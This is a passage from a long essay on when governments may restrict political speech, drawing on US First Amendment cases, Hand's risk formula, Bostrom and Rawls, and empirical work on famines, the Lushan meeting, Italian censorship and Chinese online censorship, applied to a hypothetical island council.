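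A week later the justices upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times as a Socialist. Debs had told a crowd that the master class declared the war for its own ends and that workers stood to die in it. Holmes thought it enough that the natural and intended effect of the speech was to obstruct recruiting. Rawls (1981) points out in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* that the speech could have that effect only by convincing people. Debs ran again from prison in 1920 and won more than 900,000 votes. The island's council could use Holmes's reasoning even against the lawful campaign in act 3, if it made young men less willing to serve in the council's guard.

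The 1925 decision in Benjamin Gitlow's case went further. New York had made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force, and Gitlow was prosecuted for publishing a manifesto. The majority reasoned that a single revolutionary spark might smoulder for a time and then burst into a conflagration. They held that because the legislature had already judged such advocacy dangerous, prosecutors didn't need to show that this manifesto endangered anyone.

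Holmes, who had become more protective of speech by then, dissented. He answered that "every idea is an incitement" and that Gitlow's manifesto had no chance of starting an uprising. He added that if the dominant forces in the community eventually came to accept proletarian dictatorship, free speech meant letting them have their way, a view Loewenstein would have strongly opposed.

In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis explained the reason for the danger test. California had convicted Anita Whitney for helping to organise a communist party. Brandeis voted to uphold the conviction because she hadn't argued at her trial that there was no danger, but he set out a much stricter rule for future cases. Under his rule, the state may silence someone only if a serious evil is so close that it could happen before people can discuss it fully. He reasoned that if there is time to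 talk, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". The evil must also threaten grave injury to the state, so the likelihood of some violence or damage to property is not enough.

### The Communist leaders

In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. According to MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, the word "present" in Holmes's test was awkward for such prosecutions because few if any communists were calling for immediate violence.

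Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion on the first appeal, did not think a speaker should be protected merely because the feared harm was far off. Hand (1950), in *United States v. Dennis et al*, told courts to ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction needed to avoid the danger. He deliberately wrote "improbability" instead of "remoteness" because, he argued, only indifference to future people could explain preventing an immediate evil but ignoring an equally probable later one. In his view, delay matters because discussion may weaken the danger in the meantime and because guesses about the distant future are less reliable.

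Hand was right that the timing of a danger matters only because of what people can do before it arrives, and Brandeis had cared about time for the same reason. But Hand found that discussion could not be relied on against a party as disciplined as the Communist Party. With the Berlin blockade of 1948 in mind, he couldn't see how anyone could ask for a more probable danger short of the eve of war. A University of Baltimore course page on *Dennis v. United States* reports that he apparently still preferred, in private, the more protective approach he had taken in 1917, when he considered whether a magazine's words directly urged people to break the law.

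The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson's opinion adopted Hand's sentence as the rule. Vinson also said that the communists' chance of success was not the criterion, because even a hopeless uprising would do great damage. The relevant probability was therefore that of an attempt, which is higher than that of success. But the loss should then be smaller, since a failed uprising leaves the government standing. Vinson called protection from armed overthrow the ultimate value of any society but also counted attempts that could not succeed, so he left unclear which loss he was weighing.

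Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought judges could not make such forecasts. They would have to predict foreign crises, the effect of propaganda and the decay of their own government, and their answers would only reflect their politics. The other opinions in *Dennis* support his view. Hand could hardly imagine a more probable danger, while Justice William Douglas, dissenting, found it inconceivable that the communists would succeed, and neither judge put a number on the probability. Douglas called the communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" and noted that the trial record contained no evidence of how strong they were.

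Douglas also noticed that guilt depended on the teacher's intent, which matters for the seminar in act 2. The trial judge had told the jury that a college course explaining communist theory was lawful, and the books could stay on library shelves. The crime was teaching them with the intent to bring about what they recommended. A teacher who thought the books were wrong could therefore assign them safely, but one who believed them might go to prison. Mill wanted students to hear an argument from someone who believes it, and this rule would remove that teacher.

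### The present American rule

The Court retreated within a few years. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), it held that the law used against the communists covered only efforts to instigate action, not the teaching of violent overthrow as an abstract principle. Under this narrower reading, it ordered the acquittal of five defendants.

The current rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which held that a state may punish advocacy of force only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally where hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. In his speech he said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people. The justices overturned his conviction and overruled *Whitney*.

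In *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court did not overrule *Dennis*. A footnote treats *Dennis* as an application of the same principle, though Justice Douglas wrote in a separate opinion that *Dennis* had distorted Holmes's test "beyond recognition".

These tests give different answers about the pamphlet in act 4:

| Test | What the authorities must show | The pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
| *Schenck* and *Debs* (1919) | The words are likely, and meant, to obstruct the government's work, at least in wartime | Punishable if it might discourage islanders from joining the guard |
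| *Gitlow* (1925) | The legislature has reasonably declared this kind of advocacy dangerous | Punishable |
| Brandeis in *Whitney* (1927) | Serious harm is too close for discussion to prevent it | Free |
| *Dennis* (1951) | The evil, discounted by its improbability, outweighs the loss of speech | Probably free for a lone writer, but not for a large, disciplined party |
| *Brandenburg* (1969) | The speaker aims at lawless action at once and is likely to produce it | Free |

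A court could punish the speaker in act 5 under any of them if the crowd looked ready to act. Hand would have protected the campaign in act 3, because he thought the First Amendment covers every call for constitutional change by lawful means, however revolutionary the change.

### A rule about content instead of danger

Most countries have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets governments restrict expression for reasons such as national security and public order if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. But the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) says in paragraph 23 that governments may never use these reasons to muzzle "any advocacy of multi-party democracy, democratic tenets and human rights". The committee monitors compliance with the treaty, and its interpretations carry weight, but they don't bind governments as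 the treaty does.

The committee cites its 1994 decision about Albert Mukong, a Cameroonian journalist who opposed one-party rule. Cameroon had jailed him and argued that he had ignored the country's political situation and its struggle for unity. The island's council would argue much the same. The committee replied that a government can't protect national unity by silencing people who want multi-party democracy.

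Under this rule, protection depends on what the speaker advocates. An islander who wants competing parties and a fair vote has the committee's full support, even if the old factions are restless. If the teacher in act 2 would prefer a hereditary king, the council has to pass only the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality before restricting what the teacher says. The rule sensibly protects people's power to change their government, but it leaves part of the inquiry into alternatives less secure. Its protection is also limited because the covenant lets a state suspend freedom of expression, as far as strictly necessary, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The UN Human Rights Committee says that no emergency can make it necessary to suspend freedom of opinion, so the reader in act 1 remains free to hold any view.

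### What happens when the loss is enormous

Hand's formula is easier to examine with letters. If P is the probability that the speech leads to the evil, L the loss if it does, and B the cost of the restriction to free speech, then the authorities should restrict when

P × L > B

Hand had used the same three variables in 1947 to define negligence, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A barge owner can look up what cargo costs and how often ropes fail, but nobody has comparable records of how often seminars lead to harm or how severe that harm is.

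A more basic problem with the formula is that the probability needed to justify a restriction falls as the feared loss grows. Dividing both sides by L shows that the authorities may restrict speech whenever P is greater than B divided by L. Suppose that closing the seminar does as much harm as 100 deaths. If the feared riot would kill 1,000 people, the council may close the seminar only if the chance of a riot is more than 10 per cent. If it fears a war that would kill a million, a chance of just over one in 10,000 is enough.

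The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers far larger losses in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gains much stronger powers to police individuals or to make states cooperate. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.

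Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include ideologies and designs for institutions, so in principle a political idea could be a black ball. If only Hand's formula mattered, the council could close its seminar over a one in 12 million chance that the discussion would lead to the deaths of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people. Nobody can tell a chance that small from one a hundred times smaller, and a frightened official could imagine almost any book leading to such a disaster.

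Bostrom doesn't recommend this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he doesn't conclude whether stronger policing would, on balance, be worth its dangers. His argument supports policing acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, and debating who should govern is seldom such an act. He also calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", since other people can rediscover what the censor has hidden.

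The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, worries that extreme and very unlikely scenarios are as bad a guide to policy as unusual cases are to law. That seems right as a warning to the council, but it doesn't show that we should ignore very unlikely disasters, since people sensibly insure against house fires.

### The loss on the other side

Bostrom himself mentions a danger that is easy to leave out of Hand's formula. If a harmful ideology ever captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Stopping inquiry can therefore cause a disaster too, by preserving a bad order. Hand knew that official opinion may be wrong and that criticism helps to correct it, but a judge could easily treat B as the disappointment of a few speakers. It is clearer to count this danger separately, and to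 allow for the possibility that a ban doesn't work. The authorities should then restrict when

s × P × L > B + q × r × D

The new letters are:

- **s**, the share of the danger that the ban would remove
- **q**, the chance that the existing order has a grave flaw
- **r**, the amount by which the ban reduces the chance of correcting that flaw
- **D**, the harm done if the flaw remains

B now covers only the other costs to free speech, such as the wrong done to the teacher.

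In an invented example, the council's ban removes all of the danger (s = 1). Open debate would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of restarting the war (P = 0.001), and the war would kill a million people, so the ban averts 1,000 deaths on average. But the ban also cuts the chance of correcting a grave flaw by 30 percentage points (r = 0.3), and the flaw, if uncorrected, would eventually kill 500,000 people, perhaps through a famine the council failed to foresee. B is set at zero, which is generous to the council because it assumes that silencing people does no harm in itself.

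The ban is worth having only if the chance of a grave flaw is below about 0.67 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it causes 750 expected deaths and prevents 1,000. At 2 per cent, it causes 3,000, three times as many as it prevents. A council that has governed well for a few years might honestly believe there is a 98 per cent chance that it has no grave flaw, but on these figures it should still allow the debate.

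The result also depends on the other numbers. If the ban removes only half the danger, it averts 500 deaths and fails even at a 0.5 per cent chance of a flaw. A six-month ban after a ceasefire looks much better, because it hardly affects the long-run chance of correcting anything. With r at 0.01 and a 2 per cent chance of a flaw, it would lead to 100 expected deaths. But it might also save fewer lives, if the factions waited for it to end.

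A very large L no longer decides the matter by itself. If the council says that a war could kill 100 million people, its critics can say that an order nobody may question could do just as much harm. When L and D are equal and B is zero, L and D cancel out, leaving only the question of whether s × P is greater than q × r, so the council would have to show that the debate is more dangerous than its own possible mistakes.

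The numbers are still hard to find, though there is at least some historical evidence on whether rulers can discover their own flaws without open debate and whether bans reduce violence. The council is badly placed to estimate q, because it would be judging itself after silencing the people most likely to disagree.

### Why Rawls would not do the sum

Rawls thought this whole approach was a mistake. In the lecture that lists his three fixed points, he says that Hand's rule, as the Court adopted it in *Dennis*, reads like "a maxim of decision theory" and suits a constitution that justifies every decision by the net balance of social advantages. Under such a constitution, Brandeis's demand that the danger be imminent can look irrational, and sometimes suicidal.

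Rawls traces the problem with the danger test to Holmes, who took it from the criminal law of attempts, which deals with how close someone came to committing a crime. Judges who apply the test to politics start to treat dangerous speech as a sort of ordinary crime, and they find speech dangerous when they dislike it or when the country is at war. Rawls suspects this is why Holmes voted to imprison Debs in 1919 but would have freed Gitlow in 1925. He thinks judges should consider the role of the speech instead, because citizens need political argument, including argument for revolution, to judge whether their basic institutions are just.

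For this reason, he says, the danger of political speech is "beside the point". He imagines a democracy considering whether to give up its nuclear weapons in the hope that a hostile, nuclear-armed autocracy will do the same. Disarming might be disastrous, but the people are entitled to make that decision, so they must be able to discuss it. The same could be true of the island. Replacing the council may be the most dangerous choice its people ever face, which is a strong reason to discuss it first.

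Rawls would allow political speech to be restricted only in a constitutional crisis that stops free institutions from working, and only if there is no other way to prevent a greater loss of basic liberties. A war or a grave emergency is not enough, and he points out that the United States held elections during its civil war. He thinks no constitutional crisis of this kind has ever occurred in American history. On this view, the Union army was wrong to arrest Clement Vallandigham, a former congressman, for an antiwar speech in May 1863. Ohio still held its election for governor that October, with Vallandigham as a candidate.

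Rawls's position is more principled than Hand's, but it still depends on a judgement about danger. He trusts moderately well-governed democracies to survive subversive advocacy because he assumes that people seldom rebel unless they have suffered serious injustice for some time. In Hand's terms, Rawls thinks P is very small. He also says that basic liberties have priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", which depend on a society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its level of economic development. Douglas made a similar concession in *Dennis* when he wrote that less resilient nations might have to jail people merely for speaking their creed. The island's council will say that it governs one of those nations. But if its courts are open and it could hold the vote the law provides for, it is not yet in the kind of crisis Rawls describes.

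### When there is no time to answer

Medina's objection to Rawls is that a democracy may wait too long if it waits for a crisis. This objection is strongest when the harm is fast and irreversible, because a government might be working normally the day before a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks a new danger could come with only hours or days of warning, and Hand complained that the communists wanted freedom to prepare until the government was least ready for them.

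Political argument usually takes time to do harm. It has to persuade readers, who then have to find one another, get weapons and agree on a plan. Other people can answer the argument at the first step, and the police can intervene at the later ones without banning anyone's opinion about the constitution.

Instructions for making a weapon are different because they can cause harm without persuading anybody. If someone publishes a simple method for growing a lethal virus, one reader who already wants to kill is enough, and a critic's reply can't stop the method from working. Scanlon excluded such recipes from his principle for roughly this reason. Douglas, who voted to free the communist teachers, said he would have had no doubts about convicting them if they had taught bomb-planting or sabotage.

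The extended formula gives the same result. A ban on the virus recipe hardly affects anyone's ability to find out whether the government is any good, so r is close to zero, while L could be enormous. The council can suppress the recipe and still allow both the pamphlet and debate about whether suppressing recipes is wise.

The two kinds of speech sometimes overlap. In 1979 the American government obtained a court order to stop the political magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland wrote the article to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A censor could reasonably have removed the technical details and left the argument, although Morland thought the details were part of it.

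Bostrom describes a mob that keeps growing because it kills everyone it meets who refuses to join. Such a mob would spread by threats, so it doesn't show that an idea alone could be as fast and deadly as a virus, though perhaps one could be. A state can also act against the killers without forbidding anyone to discuss the mob's beliefs.

The council has a better example on its own island. If two factions still keep rifles, each may take the announcement of a seminar as a sign that the other is about to seize power, and shoot first. Brandeis could accept a short postponement of the seminar, because the harm would come before discussion could prevent it. Rawls might have to call this a constitutional crisis or say that conditions on the island are not favourable enough for his theory to apply. Brandeis's rule seems better here, because the council can apply it without declaring that free government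 has broken down.

### What would settle the disagreement

Hand's supporters would have a strong case if they could point to debates about who should govern that led to mass killing before anyone could answer or the police could act. The speakers must not have called for immediate violence or explained how to make weapons, since Brandeis and Douglas would already let the state stop speakers who did. A ban would also have to have been likely to prevent the killing. Countries just out of civil war are the obvious place to look. Comparing places with and without bans is difficult because governments are more likely to ban debate where they already expect trouble, so a ban may look as if it caused violence that was coming anyway.

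Officials could also write down what they expect each seminar and pamphlet to cause, and let someone else check the predictions later. Jackson thought courts could not make such forecasts. If officials predict unrest no better than by guessing, no one can use Hand's formula responsibly, even if its logic is sound. If they can reliably identify the few occasions when talk is likely to lead to deaths, the case for short, narrow restrictions becomes much stronger.

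If political argument alone very rarely causes harm quickly, the two sides will agree about most seminars and pamphlets, because there will nearly always be time to answer them. They will still disagree about whether saving lives can ever justify silencing a political doctrine while free institutions are working, and counting deaths more accurately won't settle that disagreement.

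## Can rulers find their own errors when questions are closed?

The harm done by a ban on debating the existing order depends partly on whether the rulers would have found their mistakes without that debate. In the extended formula, r stood for the lost chance of correcting a flaw, and its value was only a guess. Mill doubted that rulers could manage without their critics, but he offered few cases. Economists have since studied many, including the largest famine in recorded history.

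### What the islanders must be able to find out

Joseph Raz's theory of authority at first seems like the one a competent council should choose. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz calls it the service conception because an authority earns its right to direct people by being useful to them. Placani's *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021) sets out its two main conditions. People must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Acting rightly in the matter must also be more important than deciding for oneself.

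Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. Members want the marina to run well, the board knows more about running it, and hardly anyone needs to decide about slides for herself. The rule therefore replaces each member's own reasoning about slides. The island's grain ration is as easy to justify, since an islander who tried to calculate her fair share would probably get it wrong.

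A rule against discussing who should govern is harder to justify under the second condition, because many people think a community should decide that for itself, even if it sometimes decides badly. So the council could have authority over grain without having authority over the seminar.

Raz adds that someone can be an authority only if subjects can know that the conditions hold. Otherwise people who obey the right authority do so by luck. Placani takes this to mean that subjects could find out through reasonable inquiry, and such inquiry is much of what the ban forbids.

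The council could reply that Raz's first condition compares following the council with relying on one's own judgment, not with following a different council. A mediocre council could meet this condition even if a better one were available, so the islanders may not need to discuss alternatives at all. But an islander relying on her own judgment might join her neighbours in setting up another government. To know how well that would go, she has to look at places where people have done it.

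Placani doubts that even free inquiry would be enough. An islander might have good reason to act as if the council were legitimate without having good reason to believe that it is. If so, Raz's requirement is hard for any government to meet, and closing the inquiry makes it harder.

### Eight good years

A more natural answer is that the islanders can look at the record. They can see without formal discussion that the fighting stopped and there is bread in the shops.

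A good record is evidence that a council has no grave flaw, but that evidence builds slowly, especially when a flaw would rarely cause a visible disaster. Suppose an islander thinks the council is as likely as not to have a grave flaw, and that such a flaw would cause a visible disaster in about one year in twenty. Even a flawed council would then have a 66 per cent chance of getting through eight years without a disaster. After eight good years, she should still put the chance of a flaw at about 40 per cent, and after twenty, at about 26 per cent.

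By 1957, China's Communist Party had ended a civil war and brought runaway inflation under control, and people were living longer. A year later it launched the Great Leap Forward, a crash programme of communal farming and backyard industry that ended in famine. As the economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), people don't miss the protection of democracy while everything is going well. He thought Indonesians discovered this in the financial crisis of the late 1990s, when those who had lost their livelihoods found that nobody in power had to listen to them.

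A record is also only as reliable as the people reporting it. Islanders can see their own bread, but they have to trust the council's report of how large the reserve is.

### Famine and the free press

Sen's best-known claim is that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He thinks governments can prevent famines fairly easily, for instance by giving poor people paid work so that they can buy food. A government that faces elections, an opposition and independent newspapers has to make the effort. India had famines until the end of British rule, including one in 1943, and Sen says they stopped after independence. In China, policies that were killing millions of people a year went uncorrected for three years.

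Critics have questioned what Sen counts as a famine and what he counts as a democracy. He doesn't count the famine that the authorities in the Indian state of Bihar declared in April 1967. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) reports that registered deaths in Bihar that year were 34 per cent above the 1968 level, and that in one survey daily food intake fell from 2,200 calories a person to nearly 1,200. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) objects that Sen lists Zimbabwe among the poor democracies that avoided famine. Such a loose definition of democracy, it argues, suggests that his claim was built to have no counter-examples.

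Sudan is stronger evidence against Sen's claim. It had competitive elections and a free press in the late 1980s, yet its south suffered an exceptionally severe famine. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, southerners had too few seats in the assembly and the press largely ignored them.

Floods cut Malawi's maize harvest by around 30 per cent in 2001, and the price of maize more than quadrupled. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed run from a few hundred to 85,000, and Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, settles on thousands. International observers had accepted the 1999 election as substantially free and fair, and the press was fairly free, although the state controlled the main radio stations. Rubin finds that food was high on the political agenda, and he blames the famine on a weak government's bad relations with the foreign donors it depended on.

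These cases refute the idea that elections and newspapers guarantee protection. They are weaker evidence that open discussion fails to reveal mistakes. According to Rubin, Malawi's leaders knew about the danger but lacked the means to deal with it, while in Sudan the people who were starving had hardly any voice in the discussion. A smaller share of the population also died in Malawi, below 1 per cent even on the highest estimate, compared with 4 or 5 per cent in China if 30 million people died there.

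Still, India and China differed in many ways besides their newspapers. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess avoided part of this problem by comparing 16 states within India from 1958 to 1992. They measured how much each state government increased public food distribution when harvests fell, and how much it spent on relief when floods destroyed crops. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for events that affected the whole country in a given year.

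At median newspaper circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with a 1 per cent rise in public food distribution. At the 75th percentile of circulation, the rise was 2.28 per cent. Papers in regional languages accounted for the difference. The circulation of English and Hindi papers had no clear effect, probably because they covered local disasters less and fewer of the people at risk could read them. This difference between languages makes it harder to argue that high circulation is merely a sign of a richer or better-educated state, and state income made no difference either. The link between circulation and government response also held when Besley and Burgess used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, in case something else was driving both.

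However, all those states held elections, and governments also responded more where turnout was high and the parties were evenly matched. The study therefore can't show what newspapers achieve where readers have no vote. In its theory, newspapers matter because some politicians are opportunists who help only if voters will hear about it, while altruistic politicians help regardless. The council could say that it is altruistic and doesn't need the press to motivate it. That may be true, but it can hardly say the same of every official who reports to it.

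### The letter at Lushan

In July 1959, when people in the countryside were already starving, China's leaders met privately at the mountain resort of Lushan to review their own policies. The meeting was similar to Plato's assembly before sunrise. A participant writing in Time's *No Dissent* recalls that it began cheerfully and that the Central Committee was expected to correct the most radical policies.

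Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao Zedong a private letter that criticised the Great Leap in careful terms. Mao took it as an attack on his leadership. Peng and his allies lost their posts, and in the campaign that followed the party purged or punished more than 3 million members. The Great Leap became more radical again, and 1960 was the worst year of the famine. Scholars still disagree about the death toll. *Agency and Famine in China’s Sichuan Province* gives 30 million as the conventional figure and lists later estimates that go above 45 million.

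Peng, a loyal marshal, privately questioned Mao's policy without questioning whether the Communist Party should rule China. The island's council says it would welcome this kind of criticism. But because the policy was Mao's own, admitting that it had failed would have raised the question of whether Mao should lead. When a policy is so closely tied to a top leader, allowing criticism of policy but not of the people who govern can fail to protect critics.

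The leaders also had inaccurate harvest figures. Fan, Xiong and Zhou's *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (2016) found that local officials competed to exaggerate grain yields because they knew what Mao hoped to hear. The state then took a share of the grain based on the inflated figures.

Mao came to see part of the problem. In January 1962 he told a conference of more than 7,000 officials, "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below" (Mao, 1962, *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference Convened By The Central Committee*). He complained that a lively provincial meeting had gone silent when the party secretary walked in. The previous June he had admitted mistakes of his own and asked officials to pass this on, but many districts never heard about it.

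In the same speech he insisted that democracy among the people was inseparable from dictatorship over their enemies. The party decided who the enemies were, so an official with bad news had to guess whether it would treat him as one. He had reason to be careful, because in 1957 the party had invited criticism and then punished more than half a million people as "rightists", and Peng was still in disgrace.

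A council of equals might have listened to Peng, so a defender of the council could argue that Lushan shows the danger of one overbearing leader. But the Chinese leadership had been more collective a few years earlier, and nobody outside it could say publicly that this was changing.

### Clever people choose safer subjects

A ban can also leave fewer people able to find errors. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied nearly 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's works in modern library catalogues, including later editions, and checked the names against the Church's Index of forbidden books.

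In 1470–1539, just before the Church drew up its Index, the median Italian scholar had 93 publications, compared with 53 for Europe overall. By 1680–1749 the Italian figure had dropped to 27, while Europe's was 51. The Church never censored more than about one scholar in nine, but at first it censored the most successful ones. Later the censored authors were less exceptional, and Blasutto and de la Croix think this is because the most talented had moved to safe subjects. One of their examples is Michelangelo Ricci, a competent mathematician who gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

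To estimate how much of the decline was due to censorship, they built a model in which ideas spread through books and printers choose between conformist and unorthodox work. In the model, removing 18 per cent of unorthodox books was enough to cut the unorthodox share of authors from 52 to 29 per cent over two centuries. Without censorship, average output per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher on a logarithmic scale, which doesn't mean 43 per cent more books. About half of the loss came from people switching to safer work. Italy's economic decline had roughly a quarter as much effect as censorship.

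The reliability of the 43 per cent figure depends on the model, since nobody can rerun Italian history without the Index. Italy also had wars and plagues, and lost trade to the Atlantic ports. And a count of publications doesn't measure how many of them were right. The idea that talent moves away from forbidden subjects is easier to believe than the exact number, and it should worry the council more. If the council closes the seminar for thirty years and then needs advice on reforming the constitution, it may find that its most talented people became engineers and that nobody has thought about constitutions.

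Jacobus Hyacinthus Serry, a professor at Padua, belonged to the congregation that managed the Index, but this didn't keep several of his own works off it. His case casts doubt on the idea of letting a few trusted scholars review the ban on everyone's behalf.

### Criticise the officials, leave the rulers alone

The council's strongest evidence comes from governments that forbid debate about who rules but let people complain about nearly everything else. In 2009 the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin explained why a dictator might want a fairly free press. He can learn from newspapers which of his officials are failing, but citizens can also learn from them how many other people are unhappy, which makes a revolt easier to organise. A dictator with a lot of oil can tolerate bad officials, but one with little oil needs a working economy and so has more use for honest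 reporting. The economists compared countries over time and found that dictatorships with larger oil reserves had less press freedom.

The political scientist Peter Lorentzen applied a similar idea to China in 2014. In his model, the central government lets journalists expose local officials and adjusts how much they may publish according to the level of discontent. This gives the government many of the benefits of a free press with little risk of being overthrown. Chinese censors also treat online complaints differently from online calls to organise.

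Nigeria was under military rule when famine threatened the north in 1973–74, but its newspapers were relatively free. Myhrvold-Hanssen credits them with a crucial part in getting help to the affected areas.

China after Mao is probably the most impressive case of rulers correcting their own error while questions stayed closed. From 1978 the party let farmers leave the communes and work their own plots, and harvests rose. In 1979 Deng Xiaoping declared that the Communist Party's leadership was beyond challenge. The party corrected one of the worst economic mistakes of the century without opening the question of who should rule, and hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. Anyone who says that rulers can't learn without opening that question has to explain how China's did.

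Part of the explanation is that the correction took about twenty years and came only after Mao had died. Chinese leaders also compared their economy with others, travelling to Japan, Singapore and western Europe in 1978, much as Plato's city sent out observers. They brought back many ideas about factories and ports, but adopted none about how to replace a leader.

Partial freedom has its own weakness, because the ruler decides how much to allow. If he restricts reporting when discontent is high, he loses information just when something has probably gone wrong. Journalists who know he can do this will avoid stories that come close to the limit, and officials with powerful friends will be safer from exposure than officials without them.

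### Errors that only a comparison reveals

Rulers can find many errors in policy without allowing public inquiry into alternatives to the existing order. For example, an inspector can count the sacks in a granary, and a newspaper can report that a harbour master takes bribes. The council could allow such inspections and reporting, and probably should, whether or not it restricts the seminar.

Mistakes in policies that the rulers have personally backed are harder to correct, as Peng discovered. Someone may well notice the mistake, but the rulers have a reason not to listen, and nobody else can force them to.

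Other errors lie in the order itself, and people may not see them without another order to compare it with. Suppose the council chooses its own new members, and each generation picks people slightly less willing to disagree than the last. No single choice would look wrong. The islanders could not recognise the slow decline as the result of a rule unless they knew of places that choose their rulers differently. A bad arrangement for succession is even harder to notice, because its faults may not show until a ruler has to be replaced.

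Comparison can also show that a hardship is unnecessary. When Sen was writing, the Indian state of Kerala had reduced its fertility rate to 1.7 children per woman without coercion, mainly through literacy and public discussion. China's rate was 1.9, with a great deal of coercion. Someone who knew only China might have concluded that smaller families required force. Kerala's women were unusually well educated, so the comparison doesn't settle the question, but it gives reason to doubt that conclusion. The council similarly believes that peace requires silence, and the islanders can test that belief only by looking at places that have had peace without silence.

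Sen adds that people work out what they need partly by discussing it. Islanders who have never heard anyone argue for a say in government might honestly tell the council that they don't want one, and the council would record this as contentment.

### What would settle it

Most of the evidence doesn't separate the freedom to criticise a policy from the freedom to call for different rulers, because the two usually occur together. The useful cases are governments that allow the first and forbid the second. Researchers could list serious policy failures without looking at how each one ended, then measure how long each government took to change course after someone first pointed out the problem.

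If governments of this kind changed course as quickly as democracies, r would be small for errors of policy, and the council could close the campaign without becoming much worse at governing. If they corrected the failings of local officials as quickly as democracies but were much slower to change policies the ruler had personally backed, Lushan would look like the normal result rather than the product of one man's temper, and the council would have to expect its worst mistakes to last longest.

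Such a study would miss the failures that nobody pointed out, and there are presumably more of those where pointing them out is dangerous. Archives that open after a regime falls would reveal some of them. Famine is about the easiest failure to study this way, because the deaths eventually show up in a census. A poor method of choosing rulers leaves no such record, and researchers might have to wait through several successions to tell whether a closed order's method was poor.

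## Do bans on dissent make people safer?

In March 2011 Wu Bangguo, the chairman of China's national legislature, said that the country would not let several parties take turns in office, because this could lead to "an abyss of internal disorder". King, Pan and Roberts quote him in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) and note that the Chinese government says it limits communication between citizens to protect them. The island's council makes a similar argument about the seminar.

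Even if the danger is real, a ban makes people safer only if it reduces that danger. In the extended formula, s is the share of the danger that the ban removes. If the ban does nothing to prevent a war, s is zero and the ban offers no protection, however terrible the war would be. If the ban makes war more likely, s is negative. Nobody has measured s directly, but researchers have studied what censors delete, how people respond when a ban begins or ends, and whether violence follows.

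### What China's censors delete

King and colleagues looked at which posts Chinese censors deleted to work out what the censors feared. In the first half of 2011, the researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors, who mostly worked by hand, could delete them. They then kept checking which posts disappeared.

Whether censors removed a post depended much more on the event it discussed than on the writer's opinion of the government. When people discussed a protest, or someone with a record of organising one, censors removed about 80 per cent of the posts, including those that supported the government. On subjects such as food prices and the one-child policy, they removed about 10 per cent and were no more likely to remove critical posts than friendly ones. They left up a post accusing the Communist Party of breaking its promise of constitutional democracy, but removed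 one that praised the government's compensation for demolished homes while discussing a bombing over a demolition.

This method misses posts that automatic filters stopped and posts that people were too frightened to write. To account for the filters, the same researchers wrote 1,200 posts in 2013 and submitted them to 100 websites, randomly assigning the kinds of post to accounts. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, found that writing about a protest or similar event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, but criticising the government made no clear difference.

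This evidence suggests that China's censors, whose job is to prevent unrest, worry much more about crowds than about arguments. They might leave the seminar in act 2 alone but would probably stop the campaign in act 3. However, they defined a dangerous crowd very broadly. They deleted local support for an environmental lottery, apparently because the man behind it had organised people before, even though the central government backed him. It is hard to see how this made anyone safer. They also removed criticism of censorship throughout the period, whether or not anything was happening.

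*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) argues that the original conclusion was too strong. Many of the critical posts in the 2011 data appeared while the government was seeking public comment on its proposals, and its tolerance of criticism it asked for may not extend to other criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) found a further limit in a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, who tended to allow complaints about the government's performance but block challenges to the Party's leading role. That distinction is close to the one between complaining about a policy and questioning the existing order.

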